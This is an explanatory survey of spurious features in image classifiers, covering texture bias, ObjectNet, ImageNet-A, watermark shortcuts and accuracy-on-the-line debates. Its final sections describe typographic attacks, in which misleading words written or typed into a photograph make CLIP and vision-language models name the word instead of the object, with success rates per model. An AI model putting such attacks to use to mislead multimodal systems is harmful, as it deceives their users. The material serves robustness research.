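Networks may rely on texture because they can classify many ImageNet pictures without learning the shapes of objects. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that classify a picture from small patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the pictures.

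Geirhos and colleagues therefore made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is redrawn in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The contours mostly survive, but the texture no longer predicts the label. The BagNet trained and tested on these pictures reached only 10.0% accuracy, so small patches had lost most of their value for predicting the label.

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary photographs and 16.4% on photographs restyled as paintings. Restyling does not change the correct label, since a lemur in the style of a painting is still a lemur. It may have made some objects unrecognizable, but a ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures reached 79.0% on such pictures. At least 62.6 points of the first network's drop therefore come from what it had learned and not from information missing from the pictures. This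 part of the drop could reflect unfamiliarity with painted pictures in general as well as reliance on texture.

The same ResNet-50, trained only on restyled pictures, had a shape bias of 81% on the conflict pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had made those with a different style-transfer algorithm, so the network could not have succeeded just by learning one algorithm's traces. But training only on restyled pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of pictures recovered most of the loss, and fine-tuning that network on ImageNet recovered the rest. The last column of this table gives a score for object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects as well as naming them.

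| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy, first guess | ImageNet accuracy, top 5 | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.9% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 82.6% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 92.1% | 74.0 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76.7% | 93.3% | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the better detection scores to shape, which makes sense because the boxes follow an object's outline. But the network trained only on restyled pictures (second row) had a strong shape bias and detected objects no better than the ordinary one. Detection improved only when the training data included both ordinary and restyled pictures, so variety may have mattered as much as shape.

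The evidence on robustness is clearer. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained only on restyled pictures did better than the ordinary one under almost every distortion they tried, including noise and changes of contrast, although it had not trained on any of them. The exception was blur, perhaps because paintings contain a lot of fine detail.

### Drawings, silhouettes and crosses

Later researchers also collected drawings and other art made by people. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of them. These images are closer to what a deployed model might receive than a cat with elephant skin is, but they make it harder to tell why a model fails. A cartoonist who leaves out a dog's fur may also enlarge its head, so a model could fail because of the missing texture,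 the altered shape or the unfamiliar medium.

Tests that break up an object's outline give more control. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared how well people and networks recognise objects from fragments of their contours. It reports that models began to approach human performance only when their training sets reached about 5 billion examples. People recognise objects more easily from fragments that run along the contour than from fragments without a direction. Models with the same preference did better, and the preference grew with the size of the training set. Training a model to join up contours also gave it a high shape bias. Unlike in some cases of simplicity bias, more data seemed to push networks towards the more complex cue.

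A much broader comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of varied design and training. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall form. No network reproduced the human pattern across all of these conditions, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. People did consistently better than the networks whenever overall shape was the only cue, as EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* also reports.

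Geirhos and colleagues pointed out a weakness of silhouettes, which is that they look unlike anything in most training sets. A follow-up experiment by Kato and colleagues partly addresses this. They filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the cat or butterfly easily, while most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "nematode". Crosswords and chain mail look like many small crosses, so the answers evidently came from the pattern inside the outline and not just from the images being unfamiliar.

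The seriousness of these errors is debatable, because "crossword puzzle" describes part of the picture, much as "volleyball" did for the small dog in a volleyball scene. The finding about plain silhouettes doesn't have this problem, since a black shape has no competing pattern to name.

### Models trained on pictures and text

In the study by Kato and colleagues, models trained on images and text together clearly matched people better overall than conventional image networks did. They lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or when they had to judge it in isolation, dpa-AFX reports. So their better overall match does not appear to come from a better grasp of whole shapes.

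Researchers can also ask a vision-language model what it would call an object. Children learning a new word tend to extend it to things of the same shape, even if the colour or texture differs. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested whether vision-language models do the same. They showed a model an object with an invented name, followed by an altered version, and asked it to rate from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. They altered the objects in up to 20 steps, for instance by giving them a slimy surface, bending their outline or removing parts. Thirty people rated 800 of the same pairs, with three ratings per pair.

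People and models both found changes of shape less acceptable than changes of texture. The models, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also applied the new name too broadly, using it for altered objects that people rejected.

This result is very different from that of the early CNNs, which classified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, but the two are not directly comparable. A slimy surface does not suggest another familiar category, as elephant skin does. The newer models could also compare two pictures side by side. Edits of texture and shape have no common scale, so a bent outline might have had more effect simply because the edit was larger. Tür and colleagues used image generators for these edits, and when they checked 100 of the more complex ones by hand, 18 were faulty or otherwise unsuitable.

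### Whether networks really prefer texture

The strongest challenge to the original finding comes from Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed texture, shape or colour and measured how far accuracy fell. This measures reliance on each cue without making texture and shape conflict and forcing a choice between them. By this measure, CNNs were not inherently biased towards texture. They were very sensitive to local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and modern training methods reduced this sensitivity. Models trained on pictures and text came closest to people.

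These results can both be true, because a conflict test measures which cue a classifier follows when the cues disagree, while a suppression test measures how much accuracy it loses without one of them. In a hypothetical example, texture indicates the right label 95% of the time and shape 94%. As with the cows and camels, the best rule follows the cue with the larger log-odds, which here is texture (2.94, against 2.75 for shape). A classifier using this rule always names the texture on conflict pictures that make both cues clear, so its shape bias is 0%. Without texture, it can use shape instead and loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

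The relevant result depends on how the content changes. A pencil drawing of an elephant removes its texture, so tests that suppress texture better indicate how well a model will perform on it. The conflict test is closer to the case of a sofa covered in leopard print, which has a misleading texture.

The more basic objection that style transfer damages shape, leaving texture as the only cue, cannot fully explain why networks name the texture. People saw the same pictures and mostly named the shape, and so did the ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures, so the shapes must have been legible. Kato and colleagues also found that local patterns overrode outlines when they filled the outlines with crosses.

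Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers combined, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either one. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) placed new textures on computer models of objects. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their shape bias was therefore about 56%, although they identified the shape far less often than people, who did so in 87% of trials.

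The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told people, but not the networks, which cue to name. The researchers reply that even if every texture answer from the networks had been a shape answer, the networks' accuracy on shape would have been 61%, well below people's.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as texture. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies of the same object, so their "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles. A network that classifies a cat covered in little bottles as "bottle" may be responding to the bottles' outlines, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape.

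Papers disagree less about how networks handle the arrangement of parts into a whole. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that CNNs encode short stretches of edge and the relations between them but do not appear to represent an object's overall shape. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) defends the texture finding and also says that networks lack sensitivity to global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) calls the choice between shape and texture artificial and argues for models that combine local texture with the overall arrangement.

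It is still unclear whether texture is a spurious feature. Unlike the grass around a cow, elephant skin is part of the animal, and in photographs it almost never appears on anything else. Calling the cat with elephant skin an elephant is an error only if shape decides what the picture shows. People usually name objects by shape, but the experiment's instructions didn't specify that they should. In other tasks, texture may be the core feature. A field in a satellite image can have any outline, and its texture may be the best evidence of what is growing there. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on everyday photographs, satellite images and medical images each prioritise different cues, so a preference for texture that causes errors on drawings could be appropriate for classifying land cover.

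## Ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong

Most of the evidence on backgrounds and texture comes from edited pictures, and the editing itself can lower accuracy. Two test sets from 2019 use unedited photographs instead. For ObjectNet, researchers chose the content changes in advance. They asked people to photograph household objects in unusual positions and rooms, whether or not a model would misclassify them. For ImageNet-A, researchers collected photographs from the web and kept only those that one type of network got wrong.

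### Household objects in unusual positions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their homes. The instructions for each photograph specified a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations, all chosen at random. A phone app showed a box turning into the required position and kept the box on the camera screen as a guide. The app described nearly all objects only in words, because example pictures might have led people to choose similar-looking objects.

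Random assignment breaks the link between an object and its surroundings. If hammers appear in bedrooms as often as pillows do, a bedroom gives no information about the label. This is more like giving the cows and camels random backgrounds than swapping their backgrounds, so it mostly removes helpful cues. Some links survive, such as the tendency Barbu and colleagues note for certain types of object to have particular colours.

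The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 types of object. They discarded many because workers had photographed a picture on a screen, or had used the same backgrounds as others at a shared site. Checkers rejected only clear violations of the instructions, so difficult photographs stayed in. ImageNet has labels for 113 of the object types, so the researchers could test networks trained on ImageNet on those types without further training.

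Barbu and colleagues tested six such networks, released between 2012 and 2018. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same object types. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, recognised 29% of the objects. Newer networks scored higher on both test sets, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95% when asked which objects were in a scene.

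To explain the drop, the researchers compared ResNet-152's accuracy across rooms, rotations and camera angles. For each type of object, they ranked the four rooms by accuracy, then averaged the results at each rank over all types. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. They conclude that these three factors account for much of the drop, since accuracy mostly returns to its usual level with only the best conditions.

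This breakdown probably overstates the effects, because ranking produces a gap even where none exists. Suppose the room made no difference, and the network recognised 29% of every type of object in every room. With about 160 photographs per type, each room has about 40, and accuracy on 40 photographs varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29\times 0.71}{40}}\approx 0.07,$$

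or 7 points. The best of four such results is on average about two standard deviations above the worst, which comes to roughly 15 points. The true figure for chance is a little lower, since the network finds some types of object much easier than others, but it could still explain most of the gap between rooms. The same calculation gives about 10 of the 15 points for camera angle. The overall drop on ObjectNet is not in doubt, but the share due to each change is.

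Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. Accuracy on the shared object types rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per type, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. They point out that eight photographs per type had typically added about 37 points on other datasets, and infer that the difficulty comes from the random positions and places rather than a quirk of the pictures that a network could quickly learn. But retraining the last layer only changes how a network weights the features it already has, so the small gain may mean that ResNet-152 had no useful features for a chair seen from below.

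A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), criticises the test because the networks had to classify whole, cluttered scenes rather than the labelled object alone. A network that answers "table" for a teapot standing on one makes the same debatable mistake as a network that answers "volleyball" for a small dog in a volleyball scene. Barbu and colleagues, however, say that the objects are mostly in the centre of the photographs and that many backgrounds are fairly uncluttered. Such answers may still account for some of the 40 to 45 point drop in accuracy.

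### Photographs kept because a network failed

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from photographs on iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be serious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion could occur and hand-picked clear photographs that each showed only one of the classes.

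For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80. The full test has 7,500 photographs, and they estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of these correctly.

Ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. Their scores on ImageNet-A were far lower.

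| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on restyled pictures | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs with patches of other photographs pasted in | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as much data | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned building blocks (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer, which uses no convolutions | 28.2% |

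The scores on both test sets come from networks available by about 2020 and do not indicate how well later models perform. Accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds has risen a good deal since then.

Training on restyled pictures greatly increased shape bias in the experiments on texture, but it made almost no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, where it scored below 2%. Networks trained on pictures with random backgrounds had done much better on new pictures with random backgrounds. The errors in ImageNet-A evidently do not follow one pattern that a network can learn to avoid from about 30 photographs per class.

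### What the filtering does to the scores

The two networks that filtered the photographs score zero on ImageNet-A by construction. The newly trained ResNet-50 had no part in the filtering, but it has the same design and training data as those two, so its 2.2% accuracy is weak evidence that different networks share a weakness. Testing that requires scores from other kinds of network.

Let $A$ be the filtering network and $B$ another one. After the filtering, the accuracy of $B$ is

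$$P(B\text{ right}\mid A\text{ wrong}).$$

If a network's errors were unrelated to those of the network used for filtering, it would score as well on the filtered photographs as on any others. DenseNet-121, which was not used for filtering, scored about 2%, so it gets almost all the photographs wrong that the ResNet-50s get wrong.

Networks may make overlapping errors because some photographs are harder for every network, even if the networks share no spurious feature. In a made-up example, 90% of photographs are easy, and each network gets 99% of them right. The other 10% are hard, and each network gets 25% of them right. Within each kind, the two networks' errors are independent, so the networks share no misleading cue. Both score about 92% on the full collection. After the filtering, 89% of the remaining photographs are hard, and $B$ scores 33%, a drop of 59 points.

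DenseNet-121 scored much lower than that, but the real filter was also stricter. It kept only photographs that were misclassified on all ten crops and had a low predicted probability for the correct class, which favours the most difficult photographs. The graduate students' 90% accuracy suggests that people find them much easier. Networks may fail because they learned a misleading cue or because they saw too few similar photographs in training, and accuracy alone can't show which.

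After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues report that networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. They also found that changing the colours of a photograph wrongly labelled "banana" corrected the answer. This small paired test suggests that the network relied on a spurious feature, but the researchers do not report how many photographs in ImageNet-A are misclassified for such reasons.

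Filtering also hides differences between weaker networks. AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, yet the two are less than half a percentage point apart on ImageNet-A because the filter removed the photographs that ResNet-50 can recognise and AlexNet cannot. As networks improve, their accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore barely rises until they surpass the network used for filtering, when it appears to rise suddenly.

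The scores also don't measure how often networks fail in general, because the photographs were selected. For dragonflies, the filter removed 89% of the photographs, and people picked the final 80 from the rest. Scores on the backgrounds chosen to mislead ImageNet-9 models, and on question sets selected from one model's errors, have the same limitation.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) limits this bias by including some images that a network classified correctly. The researchers rendered each 3D object in 180 random rotations and ran EfficientNet, another image network, on all of them. They selected both rotations that EfficientNet got right and rotations it got wrong, and compared people with networks separately on the ones it got right. They also showed each object upright, with no background in either version, so the paired comparison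 tests the effect of rotation. The images are less realistic than ordinary photographs because the objects float in empty space.

### Which changes accompany errors

In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) studied why classifiers make errors on ImageNet's own test photographs. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 photographs with three typical ones from the same class, which were those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest probability. The annotators marked which of 16 factors made the photograph different, such as pose, background, colour, size, texture or an object in the way, and described the difference in words. Pose and background each differed in around 80% of photographs, so the researchers used the written descriptions to choose one main factor for each.

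For each factor, they calculated

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on photographs with that main factor}}{1-\text{accuracy on all photographs}}.$$

A ratio of 2 means the network makes mistakes twice as often as usual. Across many networks, the ratios were highest for unusual textures, unusual subcategories (such as a rare breed) and partly blocked objects. Networks did comparatively well when the main difference was pose, background or colour. They also did fairly well when the object was larger than usual, but made more mistakes when it was smaller.

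This result need not contradict ObjectNet, because the two tests cover different ranges of change. A dog lying down differs in pose from a dog standing up, but ImageNet has many photographs of both. It has far fewer of chairs upside down on a bedroom floor. Likewise, annotators would mark the background as different if a cow stood in another kind of meadow, even though a model could still associate that meadow with cows. The ImageNet-9 results also suggested that misleading backgrounds rarely cause errors on ordinary test photographs. A model could therefore rely heavily on backgrounds and still have a low error ratio for background.

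The error ratios also do not show what caused the errors. A photograph whose main difference is its background probably shows a fairly typical object, which makes it easier to classify. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the accuracy of ImageNet's original labels varied across the factors much as the best models' accuracy did, so some of the apparent weaknesses may be labelling mistakes.

Training on larger datasets improved accuracy across the factors, but methods designed to make networks more robust did not significantly improve it. Randomly changing colours during training helped with unusual colours and brightness but made networks worse at unusual poses.

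### Accuracy on the line

Among the models in ImageNet-X, overall accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy on each factor. A similar pattern appears between test sets. Suppose one plots each model's accuracy on an ordinary test set along the horizontal axis and its accuracy after a distribution shift along the vertical axis. On many benchmarks, the points lie close to a rising straight line:

$$\text{accuracy after the shift}\approx \alpha+\beta\times\text{ordinary accuracy},\qquad \beta>0.$$

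Researchers call this "accuracy on the line". ObjectNet shows at least the upward trend, since networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet.

The models that are most accurate before a shift are usually the most accurate after it. If some models owed their high accuracy before the shift to spurious features, they should do worse than others once those features no longer accompany the label. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers therefore commonly take the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

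An earlier study of domain generalization supports the same conclusion. Domain generalization is the attempt to train models that work on data from new sources, such as another hospital or another style of picture. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared training methods on DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets. Careful ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed for domain generalization. If spurious features were greatly lowering accuracy on these datasets, methods meant to avoid them should have done better than ordinary training.

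However, the line describes how models compare with each other, not how well each one performs. On ObjectNet, the six networks broadly kept their order, but each lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy.

### Test sets that leave the correlation intact

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025; also presented at ICLR 2026). They argue that most of these test sets preserve the spurious correlation, so a model that relies on it loses no accuracy. They call such a benchmark misspecified, meaning that it does not test what its makers intended.

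Their paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. Such a feature must help on the training data, and its link to the label must change so much in the test data that using it does harm. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a paper with the same lead author, describes two ways this can happen. The link can reverse or become weak enough compared with the surrounding noise.

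The cows and camels example shows why a modest weakening of the link between background and label is not enough to change the order of the classifiers. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 90% of new photographs, down from 95% in training. The rule that uses only the background then scores 90%, ahead of the shape rule at 85%, and the classifier that uses two shape cues and the background scores 95.2%. All three keep their original order, so the plot slopes upwards even though one of them doesn't use the animal at all. The background rule falls behind the shape rule only if the background agrees with the label in fewer than 85% of photographs.

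Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, then audit existing test sets and find that most leading ones still show it. The audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The researchers also applied their framework to Civil Comments, about two million public comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations were a concern in text as well. They list the few datasets that meet the conditions and suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change the data without anyone designing a test.

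They also warn against averaging results over several datasets, since the average can hide a few informative datasets among many that show no harm. *OoD Bench* (2022) supports this. It sorts benchmarks into two groups by their dominant kind of shift, and finds that training methods that do well on one group have limitations on the other.

Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. Some WILDS datasets come from real applications, and a developer whose future data will change in a similar way may reasonably want to know that the most accurate model will stay the most accurate. The developer can learn this from the line, but not whether the same model would be safe under a shift that breaks the correlation. On that point, the critique seems right.

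Accuracy with reversed backgrounds can also follow a line when plotted against accuracy on the original photographs, at least in the constructed example. Suppose several classifiers each combine two shape cues with the background and differ only in how accurate the shape cues are. Raising the accuracy of each shape cue from 85% to 95% raises the classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.3% on the original photographs and from 73.5% to 90.7% with reversed backgrounds. The two accuracies rise together even though every classifier uses the background to settle conflicts between the shape cues and loses accuracy when the background is misleading. A plot is a better test of a benchmark if it includes models that differ in how much they rely on the misleading cue.

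Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, provide such models for ObjectNet. They studied adversarial training, which prepares a network for the faint noise of an attacker by adding such noise during training. They argue that this training can make models rely more on spurious features. For a simple linear model with weights $\theta$, input $X$ and correct value $Y$, the worst noise $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$ raises the squared error to

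$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\big)^2.$$

Training therefore favours weights with a small length $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$. If a core and a spurious feature carry the same signal, a weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives a length of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each gives a length of 0.71. Spreading the weight forces the attacker to spread the noise too, so the model benefits from using the spurious feature.

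Moayeri and colleagues measured how much accuracy 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks lost on two test sets, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to ordinary photographs but leaves objects in their usual surroundings. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, that fraction was lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, so they lost more than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. The researchers attribute this to the correlations that ObjectNet breaks. They also found that these networks relied more on backgrounds in other tests, including ImageNet-9, which supports their explanation. But turning an object changes its visible outline as well as removing familiar cues, so ObjectNet changes more than spurious features.

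Some studies have found that models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can cause this pattern. Larger datasets did not fix the problem and could make it worse.

Even when models with higher ordinary accuracy do better on a shifted test set overall, they can do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted examples. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that, in one case, chest X-ray models that had improved overall did worse on patients with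 an enlarged central chest area.

OODSelect has the same weakness as the filter behind ImageNet-A. It searches for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, and such a search will tend to find this pattern for the models it uses, partly by chance. A subset is more convincing if its examples have something recognisable in common, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that theirs do.

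## Words and watermarks added to a picture

ImageNet-A shows that networks make many of the same errors, but for most of its photographs nobody knows which cue, if any, misled them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports a cue for one ImageNet class: classifiers use a watermark to recognise cartons, or cardboard boxes. Many carton photographs in the training set have see-through Chinese characters across the middle that name a carton factory or a contact person there. The researchers suspect that cartons and this kind of watermark were already linked in pictures on the web.

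A map of the pixels that most affected a ResNet-50's answer highlighted the watermark. ImageNet's own test photographs of cartons have no watermarks, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all test photographs. In this case, the ordinary test results did show a sign of the problem, but cartons are only one of a thousand classes, so their low accuracy barely affects the overall figure.

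To test whether watermarks caused the models' answers, Li and colleagues added one to the centre of every ImageNet test photograph and called the result ImageNet-W. The added watermark's characters mean "shortcut" and don't name a factory. They had found that models responded to a watermark even when its text differed from that in the training photographs.

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The models tested lost 10.7 points on average, but the average depends on which models were included, because versions of ResNet-50 lost 15 to 27 points and the others lost 3 to 14.

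Some of this loss could come from the characters covering part of the object, but that can't explain the results for cartons. Covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise, yet ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons was 40 percentage points higher with the watermark than without it.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark (points) | Change for cartons only (points) |
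|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, trained on restyled pictures | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained by filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

The overall loss and the gain on cartons can differ widely. The MAE model loses only 3.5 points overall but gains 30 on cartons, so it still relies on the watermark. The watermark probably affects its predictions mainly when a picture could plausibly show a carton, because pictures of most other objects contain better evidence for the correct label. For OpenAI's CLIP, the average probability of "carton" rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so most of its 4.4-point loss must have another cause. Its 12-point gain on cartons amounts to only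 six of the 50 carton photographs. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on cartons in LAION, which may explain why CLIP models use the watermark at all.

### Why CLIP treats a written word as evidence

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels presumably treats characters added to a picture as a visual pattern. A model trained on captions can also learn what written words mean. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP could classify a photograph by a misleading written label instead of the object shown, as Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) recount in *QuISE*. Researchers call such a label a typographic attack.

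The weakness follows from how CLIP learns. One encoder turns a picture into a vector $v$, and another turns a caption $c$ into a vector $t_c$. The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(c)=\frac{v\cdot t_c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_c\rVert}.$$

Training raises this score for a picture and its own caption and lowers it for the picture and other captions. Web pictures often contain words from their captions, for example on a shop sign or a package. Recognising the word "taxi" on a car roof therefore helps the image encoder match the picture to its caption, just as recognising the car does. Since the word and the object usually agree, training does little to make the encoder distinguish between them.

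Now suppose someone puts a note reading "taxi" next to a clock. As a simplification, treat the picture's vector as a sum, $v\approx v_{\text{object}}+v_{\text{word}}$, and give the caption vectors length 1. CLIP then prefers "taxi" whenever

$$v_{\text{word}}\cdot(t_{\text{taxi}}-t_{\text{clock}})>v_{\text{object}}\cdot(t_{\text{clock}}-t_{\text{taxi}}).$$

This comparison doesn't distinguish a written word from a depicted thing. A caption for this picture might well mention the note, so treating the two alike isn't clearly a mistake for the task CLIP learned, but it is a mistake when someone uses the score to name the object.

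In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this process inside CLIP. They typed a wrong class name onto photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the object and the word from CLIP's summary of the picture after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time.

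The researchers found that a few attention heads, components that carry information from parts of the picture into the summary, concentrated on areas with text. Reducing what these heads took from the picture weakened the word's effect on the answer, and increasing it strengthened the effect, so the heads help cause it. The head most focused on text also responded strongly to some ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags.

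Written words appear to be one of several unexpected influences on CLIP's scores. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) broke CLIP's final image representation into 30,000 components, with at most 64 active for any one picture. They estimated each component's contribution to a score as $a_j\,\partial s/\partial a_j$, where $a_j$ is the component's activation. This approximates how much the score would change without the component. They looked for components that contributed a lot but did not match the meanings they expected. Across several versions of CLIP, including larger ones, they found hundreds of surprising components linked to text in pictures, words with several meanings, compound nouns and quirks of the datasets.

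### Photographs with a misleading note

For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers then made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing painted over in the note's colour and one with the same word typed onto the blank note. All three versions contain a note of the same size in the same place, so the comparison isolates the effect of the writing.

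The researchers tested 99 models that match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and 12 that answer questions. Every model had to choose between the object and the written word, so a score below 50% means it chose the word more often. In this table, LLaVA is an open model that connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, and SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
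|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336-pixel version), OpenAI's data | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
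| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

On average, the matching models lost 26 points of accuracy with the handwritten word and 36 with the typed one. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. Nobody selected the photographs for difficulty, so these averages don't have the bias of ImageNet-A. But the written word is one of only two answers the models can choose in this test. If they could answer freely, a model might have described both the clock and the note.

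### Training data, model size and wording

The same image network, ViT-B/16, scored between 39.7% and 91.8% on the handwritten notes depending on its training data. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of captioned web pictures scored 88.7%, while a model trained on the part of that pool whose captions OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches scored 71.2%. This fits the explanation of how CLIP learns, because such a filter probably keeps a larger share of the pictures that have their own captions written in them. Westerhoff and colleagues also suspect that the filter passes on CLIP's own weakness. On CounterAnimal, by contrast, models trained on more strictly filtered data lost less accuracy when the background changed.

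Several ViT-B/32 models trained on smaller datasets recognised 73% to 91% of objects beside blank notes, and adding a word to the notes changed their scores by less than two percentage points. These models had probably not learned to read well enough for the word to affect their answers, so a small drop can be a sign of a weak model.

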